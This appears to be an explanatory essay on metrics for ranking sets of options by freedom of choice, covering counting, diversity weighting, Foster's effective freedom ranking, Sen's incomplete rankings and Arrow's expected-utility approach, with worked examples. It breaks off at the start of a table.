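# Ranking strategies only where all reasonable metrics of future options agree

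## Optionality metrics and the value judgements inside them

An optionality metric is a rule that scores or ranks sets of options by how much choice they offer. The options might be the careers open to a graduate, the parties on a ballot, or the long-run futures that a civilization could still reach. The option set consists of the options still reachable from a given position, and the metric gives that set a score or a rank. Economists and philosophers have worked on such rules since the early 1980s, mostly under the headings of freedom of choice and diversity. More recently, people who write about the long-term future and about artificial intelligence have taken up the idea.

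Keeping options open appeals most when people cannot agree on a goal. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* applies the idea to whole societies. Past generations were confident about what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants found the results appalling, so the essay recommends aiming for an intermediate state from which society can still steer towards whatever turns out to be best. Its provisional list of what such a state needs includes "preserving optionality", so that many different futures remain possible. The essay compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education keeps options open. Two parents with opposite ideas of a good life could both pay for that education. If they could also measure how much each plan keeps open, they could compare plans without first agreeing on what a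 good life is.

People want open options for different reasons, though, and the reasons do not all favour the same metric. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the economic literature by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), lists five. A set may be worth having because its best member is good, or because the chooser does not yet know what they will want later, as in the teenager's case. Free choice may make society more diverse. Choosing may exercise human faculties, and a life may have meaning only if the person living it makes the choices. Someone who cares only about the first reason will judge a set by its best option alone. Someone who cares about exercising human faculties will give no credit for adding a rotten apple to a good one, since choosing between them takes no thought.

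### Counting, and what counts as one

The obvious metric is the number of options. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that anyone who accepts three axioms must rank finite option sets by size. Under the first axiom, any two single-option sets tie. Under the second, a set of two options is better than either option alone. Under the third, adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their order. Single-option sets tie, and they stay tied as options are added to both, so sets of equal size always tie. If one set then gains an extra option, it ranks higher.

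Ranking sets by counting their options involves a value judgement, because the first axiom assumes that being left with one option is as good as being left with any other. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) kept this axiom and weakened the other two until hardly anyone would object to them. The rankings that survived were the count, a family of counts that stop rising at some ceiling, and a trivial ranking on which all sets tie. Amartya Sen, whom Barberà and colleagues quote, objected to the first axiom by imagining two ways of getting home from the office. In one case he may only hop on one leg, and in the other he may only walk normally. He thought it absurd to call himself equally free in both. Someone can still insist that the two cases tie, but that is a view about what matters, and facts about the two cases can't establish it.

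The second judgement, made before any counting, is individuation, which means deciding when two futures count as two options or one. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare ten ways of walking to work with a pair of options, one on foot and one by bicycle. The first set contains more options, but the pair arguably offers more real choice. They also point out that counting breaks down when the sets are infinite. It is not obvious why there should be ten ways of walking, since crossing at a different traffic light could make an eleventh.

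Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, give a clearer example of the problem. Suppose that having to drive a blue car and having to take the train are equally unfree. If a red car is added to each set, one traveller can choose between a blue car and a red one, and the other between a train and a red car. Few people would still call them equally free, but this is required by the axiom that adding the same option to both sets preserves their ranking.

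The natural fix is to count kinds of option. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, describe a precise way to do this. Given a list of which pairs of options are similar, they divide the set into the fewest groups in which every option is similar to every other, and the number of groups is the score. The method works even when similarity does not carry over from one pair to the next. If x is similar to y and y is similar to z, but x is not similar to z, then y can be grouped with either x or z, and the score is two both ways.

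The procedure cannot supply the list of similar pairs. For that, Bossert and colleagues appeal to "objective judgment or social norms". Their example is political parties, which they would compare on important issues such as tax, education, the environment and defence. Somebody has to decide which issues are important, and a voter who cares mainly about an issue that was left out may find two supposedly similar parties very different.

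### How much each option adds

Weighting, the decision about how much each option adds to the score, raises the same problem in another form. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, give a formula general enough to show it clearly. Each object has features, each feature f has a weight λ_f of zero or more, and the value of a set S is

v(S) = the sum of λ_f over every feature f that at least one member of S has.

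Each feature counts once, however many members share it, so similar members add less. In their example, if "mammal" is the only shared feature that anyone considers relevant, whales and rhinoceroses overlap but whales and sharks do not. If "ocean-living" also counts, whales and sharks overlap too. Assuming that each species has the same value on its own, whales and sharks are then the more diverse pair only if "mammal" has more weight than "ocean-living". A zoologist can establish that whales are mammals and live in the sea, but which fact should have more weight depends on the purpose of the measurement and on what the person measuring cares about.

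Baumgärtner argues roughly this in *Why the measurement of species diversity requires prior value judgements*, and attempts to avoid such judgements have not gone well. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees (2004) looked for a ranking of option sets that would respond to diversity without using anyone's preferences. The results depended on how one measures the distance between options, and each proposal he examined ended in an impossibility result. Bervoets and Gravel used only a ranking of pairs from most to least dissimilar, with no numerical weights. Three axioms then lead to a rule that judges a set by its two most dissimilar members. On their illustrative ranking of transport modes, a traveller who can go on foot or by train has as diverse a set as one who can also cycle or drive. The rule in effect gives the bicycle and the car zero weight, and Bervoets and Gravel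 themselves find the verdict counterintuitive.

A recent metric for AI systems involves both judgements. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want an AI system to protect people's power to attain a wide range of goals, without having to guess which goals they actually hold. Their score for one person is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the person's possible goals, C is the chance of attaining a goal (discounted for delay), and ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who can pick any one of eight goals and be sure of attaining it scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The exponent ζ does the weighting. At ζ = 2, which they favour, four goals at even odds add 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the sum, half of what two certain goals add. At ζ = 1 the two cases would come out the same.

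The formula treats every goal on the list alike, so its result depends on how the designer divides goals into entries. Entering one goal in five slightly different versions multiplies its contribution by five. Heitzig and Potham call ζ a normative parameter, and they list the choice of goals and the level of detail in the system's world model among the places where things could go wrong.

### Five plans and two counts

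This example applies two metrics with different value judgements to five invented plans. Each plan leaves certain futures open. The letter in a future's label marks its kind, so a1 and a2 differ about as much as two walking routes, while a1 and b1 differ as much as walking and cycling.

| Plan | Futures left open | Number of futures | Number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1, a2, b1, c1 | 4 | 3 |
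| B | a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | a1, a2, b1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | a1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | b2, c2 | 2 | 2 |

Plan B comes first if one counts futures and ties for last if one counts kinds. Both counts are special cases of the formula from Nehring and Puppe. Suppose each future a plan keeps open adds x to its score, and each kind of future adds y. Setting y to zero gives the count of futures, and setting x to zero gives the count of kinds. When both weights are positive, plan A scores 4x + 3y and plan B scores 5x + y, so B beats A exactly when x is more than twice y. Anyone who asks which of the two plans keeps more options open is therefore asking, perhaps unknowingly, how x compares with y.

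One response is to rank plans only where both counts agree. The admissible set is the collection of metrics that people accept as reasonable and therefore consult. Here it contains only the two counts, though which metrics belong in it is a separate dispute. The intersection ordering, also called the unanimity ordering, ranks one plan at least as high as another only if every admissible metric does. One plan dominates another when every admissible metric ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Economists have long used this method. Foster, for instance, applies it to the different preferences a person might turn out to have and calls the result the effective freedom ranking.

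On the two counts together, plan A dominates C, E and D, plan C dominates E and D, and plan E dominates D, which settles six of the ten possible pairs. Plan B also dominates D, because it has more futures and the same number of kinds. But B has more futures and fewer kinds than A, C or E, so the intersection ordering leaves those three pairs unranked and is therefore incomplete.

Two plans are equal only when every admissible metric gives them the same score, as both counts would for E and a sixth plan that left open just a1 and b1. Unranked plans need not be equal. In the example, A and B are unranked, and so are B and C. If unranked meant equal, A would have to equal C, but A dominates C, with four futures to three and three kinds to two. Choosing between equal plans by coin toss loses nothing on any admissible metric. Choosing between A and B that way always gives up something, either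 one future or two kinds of future.

Someone wary of all metrics might use set inclusion instead, which ranks one plan at least as high as another only if it contains every option in the other. Inclusion needs no weights, and it ranks A above C, and A, B and C above D. Since no other plan contains b2 or c2, it leaves E unranked against every other plan, even D, which keeps one future while E keeps two of different kinds. The two counts together rank E above D, and A and C above E.

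The three extra verdicts and the remaining unranked pairs both depend on where the lines between kinds fall. Suppose a critic argues that b and c are one kind of future. Plan A now has two kinds and E has one. The seven rankings all stand, but B now dominates E as well, because it has five futures to E's two and ties with E on kinds. Redrawing one boundary has ranked a pair that had no ranking, although the plans themselves have not changed. Agreement between metrics is therefore only as good as the judgements that went into them, and a questionable boundary will affect every metric that uses it.

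The proposed remedy accepts that no single metric is neutral and tries to make the choice of metric matter less. It uses many metrics, built on different judgements about what counts as an option and how much it adds, and ranks one strategy above another only when all the reasonable metrics agree. Supporters hold that this gives people who disagree about values some reason to accept the ranking, and that when the metrics conflict, it is more honest to leave the strategies unranked than to pick a favourite metric. Critics who want a complete ranking reply that somebody will still have to choose between the unranked strategies, and that combining the metrics with explicit weights would be better than offering no ranking where guidance is most needed. Another objection is that extra options can be worthless, or take more effort to sort through than they are worth, so a plan could score higher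 on every measure of optionality and still be the worse plan.

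## The case for ranking only where every metric agrees

A ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked need not be unfinished, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Reason and Justice* (2016). Someone can reason about two options as far as possible and still have no grounds for putting either one first. Leaving them unranked is then correct, and ranking them would add a judgement that the reasons do not support. Foster's effective freedom ranking turns this idea into a precise rule for comparing sets of options.

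### Gaps as conclusions

Sen's example is a man called Ashraf, who fights terrorism in West Asia. A terrorist group threatens to flatten the historic city of Nineveh, killing nobody, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can stop only one of the attacks. Sen thinks Ashraf may reflect hard on this and still be unable to say that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, or the reverse. But he can rank many other pairs of options. For instance, he would let Nineveh be destroyed if the alternative were the destruction of all of Syria.

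Ashraf has left no question about the pair open. He denies that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, and he also denies the reverse. These two judgments conflict only if, whenever one option is not at least as good as another, the other must be better. That is an extra assumption, and Sen asks anyone who makes it to give a reason. He thinks it begs the question to reply that a complete ranking would help with decisions, and he adds that people can choose sensibly from an incomplete one.

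Different units alone don't make such pairs hard to rank. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, although no common unit measures both. Likewise, among the five invented plans, we need an exchange rate between futures and kinds to rank a pair such as A and B, but not to put plan A above plan C.

Sen also distinguishes tentative gaps, which more information or more thought could close, from assertive gaps, which remain when the reasoning is complete. Many gaps between real long-run strategies will be tentative, because nobody knows exactly which futures a strategy would leave open. The gap between plans A and B is assertive, because everyone already knows which futures the two plans leave open, and further study wouldn't help anyone who accepts both counts rank them.

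In the political version of the argument, two people both value economic equity and personal liberty but weight them differently. They will disagree about some policies, but they can act together on any comparison that comes out the same under both sets of weights. Sen points out that Adam Smith would probably have given markets more room after the abolition of slavery than Mary Wollstonecraft would have liked, but both firmly supported abolition. They could agree on an urgent reform without agreeing on an ideal society. Slavery was indefensible on either view, though, so the example is little evidence of how often people agree on closer questions.

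Economists are still developing the idea. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) apply it to problems such as global environmental policy and pandemic response, where people disagree about how much weight to give to inequality. They study welfare rankings that may leave some pairs of options unranked but must still meet some basic conditions, such as counting a change as an improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody.

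### The effective freedom ranking

Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, a paper that dates from 1993, considers a person who must choose between sets of options before knowing what they will want. Take a finite list of options and a list of m preferences that the person might turn out to have. Each preference orders all the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. Write u_j(A) for the score of the best option in set A under preference j, on any scale that gives better options higher scores. Then

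A ranks at least as high as B if and only if u_j(A) ≥ u_j(B) for every j from 1 to m.

Each preference gives one metric, which ranks sets by their best option. The effective freedom ranking is the intersection ordering of those metrics, so strict rankings, ties and gaps work as they did for the five plans.

Suppose that Jill, a new graduate in Foster's example, can only become a civil engineer. Letting her become a teacher too makes her freer if at least one of her possible future preferences ranks teaching above civil engineering. If none does, her freedom stays the same, because she would never have a reason to switch. If we measured freedom by simply counting options, the extra career would make her freer in both cases.

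Foster adapts another example from Sen, with three good options ("great", "terrific" and "wonderful") and three bad ones ("bad", "awful" and "dismal"). The person might order the options within each group in any way, but every admitted preference puts each good option above each bad one. The set containing only "great" therefore ranks above the set of all three bad options, even though it is smaller and the two sets share no options. When two sets each contain a good option, the bad ones make no difference, and one set ranks at least as high as the other only if it contains all of the other's good options.

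A set covers an option if, whichever preference the person ends up with, the set contains something at least as good. A set covers its own members and may also cover options outside it. For example, the set containing only "great" covers "dismal". Foster shows that A ranks at least as high as B in the effective freedom ranking exactly when A covers everything that B covers. The ranking is therefore set inclusion, applied after adding to each set every option it covers.

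Ranking only where every metric agrees also gives ties and unranked pairs different practical meanings. If A and B tie, someone who already has A gains nothing by adding B, because the best options in each are equally good under every preference. If A and B are unranked, each contains something that beats everything in the other under some preference, so having both sets is strictly better than having either one alone. Someone who recorded an unranked pair as a tie would therefore miss the benefit of keeping both sets open.

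### From one preference to all of them

How many pairs of sets can be ranked depends on the list of preferences. If there is only one preference, u₁(A) and u₁(B) are two numbers, and either they are equal or one is larger, so every pair can be ranked. A set is then exactly as good as its best option. Any other option adds no value, because the person already knows that they would never choose it.

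At the other extreme, the list contains every possible preference, and the ranking shrinks to set inclusion. The proof has two parts.

1. Suppose A contains every option in B. Whatever the preference, B's best option is also in A, so A's best is at least as good. A therefore ranks at least as high as B.
2. Suppose instead that B contains some option b that A lacks. One of the possible preferences puts b above everything else. Under that preference B's best option is b, and everything in A is worse. A therefore does not rank at least as high as B.

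A ranks at least as high as B exactly when A contains every option in B, because any option in B that A lacks could turn out to be someone's favourite.

The second part needs only one preference for each option, with that option alone at the top. Six options have 720 possible orderings without ties, but six of those orderings are enough to reduce the ranking to set inclusion. A list of preferences can therefore look quite restrictive and still produce a ranking with almost no comparisons beyond the obvious ones.

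Metrics that have nothing to do with preferences lead to the same result. Suppose a metric is admissible as long as its score never falls when someone adds an option. If A contains all of B, adding options to B can produce A, so every admissible metric ranks A at least as high. If B contains an option b that A lacks, consider the metric that gives 1 to any set containing b and 0 to any other set. Adding options never lowers this score, so it is admissible, and it ranks B above A. All admissible metrics therefore rank A at least as high as B exactly when A contains B. The metric used here is a special case of Nehring and Puppe's formula, with all the weight on a single feature, being b. Foster describes set inclusion as the most incomplete ranking that is consistent with never penalizing extra options.

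Ranking more sets than set inclusion does therefore requires leaving out some preferences or metrics. In the example with six options, the set containing only "great" outranks the set of three bad options because no allowed preference puts "dismal" above "great". Most people would readily accept that exclusion, but it is still a judgement about what someone could reasonably want.

### Two tastes that disagree about every film

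The ranking can work even when preferences mostly disagree. Foster gives an example in which two preferences disagree about every individual option but still agree about many sets. Kamala judges Bollywood films by their dance scenes and fight scenes. On some nights she wants dancing and dislikes fighting, so a film's score is its number of dance scenes minus its number of fight scenes. On other nights she wants fighting and dislikes dancing, so the score is fight scenes minus dance scenes.

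On a dance night, the four films score 5 for w, something between w and y for x (say 2), 0 for y and −3 for z. On a fight night, every score changes sign. Kamala therefore ranks the films w, x, y, z on dance nights and z, y, x, w on fight nights. Since every pair of films switches order, the effective freedom ranking doesn't order any of the six pairs of single films.

Now suppose that Kamala picks two films in advance and chooses between them on the night.

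| Pair of films | Best score on a dance night | Best score on a fight night |
|---|---|---|
| w and z | 5 | 3 |
| w and y | 5 | 0 |
| w and x | 5 | −2 |
| x and z | 2 | 3 |
| x and y | 2 | 0 |
| y and z | 0 | 3 |

The pair w and z beats the pair x and y on both kinds of night. On a dance night Kamala watches w, which is better than x, and on a fight night she watches z, which is better than y. The pair w and z also beats or matches every other pair on both kinds of night. Overall, the ranking settles nine of the fifteen comparisons between pairs. Under counting, all fifteen would be ties, and set inclusion would settle none of them, since no pair contains another.

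People with the two tastes can agree that one set of options is better than another because it may hold a different good option for each of them. Similarly, the two parents with opposite ideas of a good life may disagree about every career their child could choose but agree that one school is better than another, if it leads to a better career by each parent's standards.

The agreement also doesn't depend on how often Kamala is in each mood. Kenneth Arrow proposed scoring a set by its expected best score, using a probability for each preference, which gives a complete ranking. If p is the probability of a dance night, the pair w and z scores 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, and the pair x and y scores 2p. The first pair is ahead by 3 whatever p is. The pair w and y scores 5p, and the pair x and z scores 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p, so w and y are ahead if p is more than one half and behind if it is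 less. The effective freedom ranking leaves these last two pairs unranked relative to each other.

More generally, as Foster points out, strategy A's expected score is at least as high as B's under every choice of probabilities exactly when A ranks at least as high as B by effective freedom. If A's best option is at least as good as B's under each preference, then A's expected score is at least as high whatever the probabilities. If B's best option is better under even one preference, giving that preference a probability of 1 puts B ahead. A person who has good evidence about their future tastes has a reason to use it and rank more pairs. Someone with no such evidence would have to make the probabilities up, and their ranking of w and y against x and z would depend entirely on those numbers.

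### When the choice comes before the taste

Foster compares the effective freedom ranking with a stricter relation that Sen proposed in 2002. Under Sen's relation, A ranks at least as high as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every admitted preference. The effective freedom ranking allows that option to differ from one preference to another.

- **Effective freedom:** for every preference, there is an option in A that is at least as good as everything in B.
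- **Sen's relation:** there is an option in A that, for every preference, is at least as good as everything in B.

Whenever Sen's relation ranks two sets, the effective freedom ranking agrees, because the same option works for every preference. The reverse is not always true. For example, Kamala's pair of w and z outranks x and y on the effective freedom ranking. It does not on Sen's relation, because w is the worst of all the films on a fight night and z is the worst on a dance night.

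Sen's relation has some odd properties as a measure of freedom. It cannot rank the set of three good options at least as high as itself, because none of the three is best under every preference. For the same reason, it cannot rank that set above the smaller set of "great" and "terrific". But it gives a stronger guarantee. If it ranks A at least as high as B, we can name an option in A now that will be at least as good as every option in B, whatever the person's tastes turn out to be.

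Whether a person needs that guarantee depends on when they learn their preference. If Kamala learns her mood before choosing a set of films, she has only one relevant preference and should judge each set by its best film. If she learns it after choosing the set but before choosing a film, she can match the film to her mood, and the effective freedom ranking is the natural one. But if she has to commit to a film before knowing her mood, she can't use the variety in w and z to adapt, and she risks a bad evening. Sen suggests that the stricter relation is more suitable in that case.

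Foster finds the case for Sen's relation somewhat weaker, because Sen does not fully specify how a person would choose from the set before the uncertainty ends. In Sen's own example, adding y to the pair w and z changes nothing on the effective freedom ranking, since Kamala would never watch y once she knew her mood. But if she has to commit early, she may want to avoid the worst case. Film w could give her −5 and z could give her −3, but y gives her 0 in either mood, so a cautious person would want y as an option. Sen's stricter relation leaves the two sets unranked, because neither contains a film that is best in both moods. Ranking them would require a further assumption about her attitude to risk.

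The timing matters just as much in education as in the cinema. A broad education is valuable partly because the student will know more about their own tastes before settling on a career. If the student had to commit to a career for life on the first day of school, most of the careers that the education kept open would be of little use. The effective freedom ranking therefore assumes that people will learn what they want while the options are still available and can then choose freely among them.

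### Larger menus and better outcomes

Someone who cares only about outcomes may wonder why a larger option set should matter. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, prove a link between the two that covers situations where one person's options depend on what other people want. They define a mechanism as a rule that uses everyone's reported preferences to select an outcome, as a voting rule does. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting their preferences.

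A person's menu is the set of outcomes she can bring about by varying her own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Outcomes count as one if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. For example, if a rule assigns flats to tenants who care only about their own flat, a tenant's menu consists of the flats she could get, regardless of who gets the others.

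Their lemma takes two strategy-proof mechanisms, M and N, and looks at them from one person's point of view. It shows that the following statements are equivalent:

- Whatever she and the others prefer, she finds the outcome of M at least as good as the outcome of N.
- Whatever the others prefer, her menu under M contains her whole menu under N.

The lemma also assumes that her possible preferences are "top-rich", meaning that each outcome that matters to her is the unique favourite in at least one of them. A strategy-proof mechanism always gives her the best item on her menu, so if her menu under M contains everything on her menu under N, she cannot do worse under M. If instead her menu under N contains an outcome z that is missing from her menu under M, z might be her unique favourite, because her preferences are top-rich. She would then get z under N and something worse under M, so M would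 not always be at least as good for her. The same argument reduces the effective freedom ranking to set inclusion.

The result also extends to the whole group. One strategy-proof mechanism Pareto-dominates another if nobody ever does worse under it and somebody sometimes does better. Basteck and Lojkine show that, if everyone's preferences are top-rich, this happens exactly when nobody's menu ever loses an item and somebody's menu sometimes gains one. In one of their examples, the first rule always selects alternative a. The second selects b if everyone likes b at least as much as a, and a otherwise. The second rule Pareto-dominates the first, and everyone's menu is at least as large under it.

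Top-richness is a much weaker assumption than allowing every preference. It holds, for example, when each voter has a favourite point on a political spectrum and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. But the lemma does need top-richness. Basteck and Lojkine describe a person who always ranks c last but might prefer either a or b. One mechanism gives her whichever of a and b she prefers, and another always gives her c. She is better off under the first mechanism whatever her preference, yet the menu it offers her does not contain c.

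The effective freedom ranking places the menu of a and b above the menu of c alone, because both of her possible preferences do. If we replace set inclusion with this ranking, the lemma holds without top-richness. A strategy-proof mechanism always gives her the best item on her menu, so comparing outcomes under each of her possible preferences is the same as comparing the best items on the two menus, which is how the effective freedom ranking compares them.

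So people who care only about outcomes have a reason to accept these partial rankings of menus, at least where the mechanism gives each person the best item on their menu. The guarantee covers all preferences people might have. In a particular case, someone can still do well with no choice at all, as when a disenfranchised citizen happens to agree with the majority. Basteck and Lojkine accept that set inclusion often fails to rank menus, and they also count menu items to make finer comparisons.

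### Less dependence on any one metric

The ranking still depends on values, but its defenders claim that a ranking on which many metrics agree depends less on any one of them. Suppose that plan P dominates plan Q. Adding another metric may leave the two plans unranked, but it cannot put Q above P, because at least one metric that favours P is still on the list. Dropping a metric cannot reverse the ranking either, though it may leave the plans tied. A ranking based on a single metric can reverse when that metric is replaced. For example, plan A ranks below plan B when we count futures, but above it when we count kinds.

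The same reasoning applies to two people who use different lists of metrics. If both lists include a metric that separates P from Q, the two people cannot rank P and Q in opposite orders, because any ranking either of them makes has to agree with that metric. One of them may still rank the pair while the other leaves it unranked. If the lists share no metrics, the two people can rank P and Q in opposite orders, even though each requires unanimity within their own list.

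The choice of list still matters a great deal, as the five plans show. Suppose there are three possible preferences. Each favours one kind of future, a, b or c, and is indifferent between the other two kinds and between versions of the same kind. The effective freedom ranking then puts plan A above plan B, though the counts of futures and kinds left them unranked. Plans B and D tie, because five versions of a are worth no more than one under any of these preferences, whereas the two counts put B above D. Plan E no longer ranks above D, since D offers an a and E does not.

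A critic might object that B surely offers more than D, and ask for a fourth preference that puts one version of a above everything else. B ranks above D if that version is either a2 or a3. A stays above B if it is a2, but A and B become unranked if it is a3, which plan A does not include.

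## The case for one complete ranking

Kenneth Arrow agreed that a measure of freedom should start from the many preferences a person might have. But in *A Note on Freedom and Flexibility* (1995), which Foster quotes, he also argued that the concept of freedom has no "operational meaning" unless it leads to a complete ordering, which ranks every pair of option sets, allowing ties. If a minister has to choose between two school reforms, a measure that leaves them unranked doesn't help with the decision.

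### Three axioms that rank every pair

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) derives a complete ranking without assuming one. It requires that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. It also uses the three axioms already described: single options tie, two options rank above one, and adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, keeps their order.

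An example with four options, a, b, c and d, shows why these conditions require ranking sets by the number of options they contain. The sets {a} and {c} tie, and adding b to both preserves the tie, so {a, b} ties with {b, c}. The sets {b} and {d} also tie, and adding c to both preserves that tie, so {b, c} ties with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}, although they have no option in common. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of equal size tie.

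A set of options ranks above any smaller set contained in it, so a set of five ranks above any three of its own members. Those three tie with every other set of three, so the set of five ranks above all of them. By the same reasoning, any two sets can be ranked just by counting their options.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a naive principle. Critics mostly reject the axiom that single-option sets tie. Foster's work supports rejecting that axiom rather than the other two, since weakening those leaves little besides the count and its capped versions. Sen replied to the theorem in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), published in the same issue of the journal, and Foster drew on that reply for his example of six options ranging from "great" to "dismal". On a simple count, the three bad options offer as much freedom as the three good ones.

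Peter Jones and Robert Sugden found that the same axiom conflicts with an attractive way of using preferences. Suppose that adding an option improves a set if some reasonable person would put the new option first, and otherwise makes no difference. Suppose also that every reasonable person prefers walking home to hopping home. Adding walking to a set with only hopping improves it, while adding hopping to a set with only walking changes nothing. Both additions produce the same pair, so walking alone must rank above hopping alone. Anyone who holds that the two single options tie has to give up part of this account.

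The third axiom also has a weakness, which Foster finds in the half about removing options. One list of jobs may be clearly better than another, but if a job better than any on either list is added to both, someone who judges a list by its best job will call the two lists equal. The axiom then requires the original lists to be equal too, even though one was better.

### Averaging over possible preferences

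Arrow's own method has no need for the axiom that single options tie. The person chooses a set first, learns their preference next, and then picks the best option in the set, as in the effective freedom ranking. The score of a set takes four steps to work out:

1. List the preferences that the person might turn out to have.
2. Give every option a number, its utility, under each preference.
3. Give each preference a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
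4. For each preference, find the utility of the best option in the set, multiply it by the probability of that preference, and add up the results.

The score of set A is p₁u₁(A) + … + p_m u_m(A), where u_j(A) is the utility of A's best option under preference j. Because every set has a score, any two sets can be ranked.

Suppose that Jill, the graduate in Foster's example, must choose between two training courses. A technical course would let her become an engineer or an accountant, and a care course would let her become a teacher or a nurse. She doesn't yet know whether she will prefer technical or caring work. These invented utilities cover both cases:

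| Job | Utility if she prefers technical work | Utility if she prefers caring work |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 4 |
| Accountant | 7 | 1 |
| Teacher | 4 | 6 |
| Nurse | 2 | 8 |

With the technical course she would become an engineer, for a utility of 10 if she preferred technical work and 4 if she preferred caring work. With the care course she would become a teacher if she preferred technical work, for a utility of 4, and a nurse if she preferred caring work, for a utility of 8. If p is the probability that she will prefer technical work, the technical course has an expected utility of 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p, and the care course has an expected utility of 4p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 4p.

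The technical course wins by 7 to 6 at p = 0.5, but the care course wins by 6.8 to 5.8 at p = 0.3. The ranking switches at p = 0.4, and a new graduate may have no way of telling whether p is above or below that value.

The result depends on the utilities as well as the probabilities. Suppose someone doubles every number in the last column, on the grounds that Jill would care more about her job if she turned out to prefer caring work. She still ranks the four jobs the same way under each preference, but at p = 0.5 the care course now scores higher, 10 to 9. The effective freedom ranking does not change, because it only compares utilities within one column. Foster notes that Arrow's measure is easy to compute once people agree on the utilities and probabilities, but that this agreement may be hard to get in practice.

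Averaging also creates ties that break when the same option is added to both sides. In Foster's film example, if dance nights and fight nights are equally likely, the single films w, y and z all have an average score of 0. Kamala loves w on a dance night and hates it on a fight night, feels the reverse about z, and is indifferent to y on both. When y is added to each of the other two, the pair w and y scores 2.5, while the pair z and y scores 1.5. This is because Kamala likes w on a dance night much more than she likes z on a fight night, and with y available she no longer has to watch either film on its bad nights.

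The simple count is a special case of Arrow's method. Foster derives it by treating every possible ordering of the options as equally likely and setting an option's utility equal to the number of options, itself included, that it matches or beats. With three options, the utilities are 3, 2 and 1. A set of one option then scores 2 on average, any set of two scores about 2.67, and the full set scores 3, so size alone decides the ranking. Defending counting on these grounds requires believing that a person is as likely to prefer hopping home to walking as the other way round.

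Economists have continued to develop the approach. Nehring, in *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, identified axioms under which a person ranks sets of options by the expected utility of the best option in each. Basteck and Lojkine cite more recent measures by Hendrik Rommeswinkel and Itai Sher that also start from probabilities over preferences. Arrow himself supported his reading of freedom as flexibility only "mildly" when he returned to the subject in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006).

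### Counting what a set covers

Foster proposed a complete ranking that needs neither probabilities nor utilities. It ranks sets by the number of options they cover. A set covers its own members and any other options that it can match or beat under every possible preference.

This measure never contradicts the effective freedom ranking. If A ranks above B in that ranking, A covers everything B covers and something more, so A's count is higher. If they tie, they cover the same options and their counts are equal. Counting makes a difference only when each set covers something the other does not.

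Foster's count gives the set containing only "great" a score of 4, because it covers "great" and the three bad options, while the three bad options together score 3. A simple count of options would put the bad options ahead by 3 to 1. The effective freedom ranking cannot compare "great" alone with the pair "terrific" and "wonderful", since any of the three might be the favourite. Foster's count puts the pair ahead by 5 to 4.

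The less is known about a person's preferences, the more Foster's measure resembles a simple count. If only one preference is possible, a set covers everything that its best option matches or beats, so the measure ranks sets by their best option. If every preference is possible, a set covers only its own members, and the measure becomes Pattanaik and Xu's count of the options in the set.

The weakness is that the score depends on options outside both sets. Of Kamala's four films, the pair w and y covers w, x and y, and the pair x and z covers x, y and z, so the two pairs tie at 3. Suppose a studio releases a film with six dance scenes and two fights. The pair w and y covers it, because w is better on a dance night and y is better on a fight night. The pair x and z does not, because the new film is better than both on a dance night. The pair w and y now leads by 4 to 3, although Kamala has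 the same films to choose from and likes them just as much.

If the studio had instead released two films with slightly more fighting than dancing, the pair x and z would have come out ahead. The old question of what counts as one option now applies to the list of all possible options. Someone has to draw up that list, and near-duplicates on it can decide the ranking.

### Combining diversity and value

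Another way to get a complete ranking is to score each set on two measures and combine the scores. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposed comparing sets by the range of their options, then looked for ways to settle conflicts between range and number. Foster considers averaging the number of options in a set with the quality of its best option, measured by how many options the best one matches or beats.

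Even a simple average of the number of options and the best option's quality can give strange rankings. Suppose one set has three options and a best quality of 7, and another has four options and a best quality of 5. The first scores 5 and the second 4.5. If both sets gain the same new option, with a quality of 8, the first scores 6 and the second 6.5. The ranking reverses because both sets now have the same best quality, while the second still has more options.

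Fayard and colleagues proposed a more careful combination in 2025. They describe each option by its level on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. With two dimensions, an option is a point on a graph, and a set covers every point that one of its options matches or beats on both dimensions. A single option at (10, 3), for instance, covers a rectangle 10 wide and 3 high. Measuring the covered area would reward sets whose options excel in different ways, but it would treat every point in the area as equally valuable. Fayard and colleagues therefore weight each point before adding up:

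Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over the region that A covers.

Here v(a) is the value the person places on point a, and φ is a function expressing their attitude to freedom. The more steeply φ rises, the more the score depends on the best options. Adding an option that is no better than an existing one on any dimension doesn't change the score, but adding one that enlarges the covered region by a measurable amount always raises it. Fayard and colleagues point out that Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu's earlier measures combining diversity and value lacked this last property.

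In their example, the value of a point is the sum of its two levels, and they try three versions of φ on three sets:

| Options in the set | φ = v | φ = v² | φ = √v |
|---|---|---|---|
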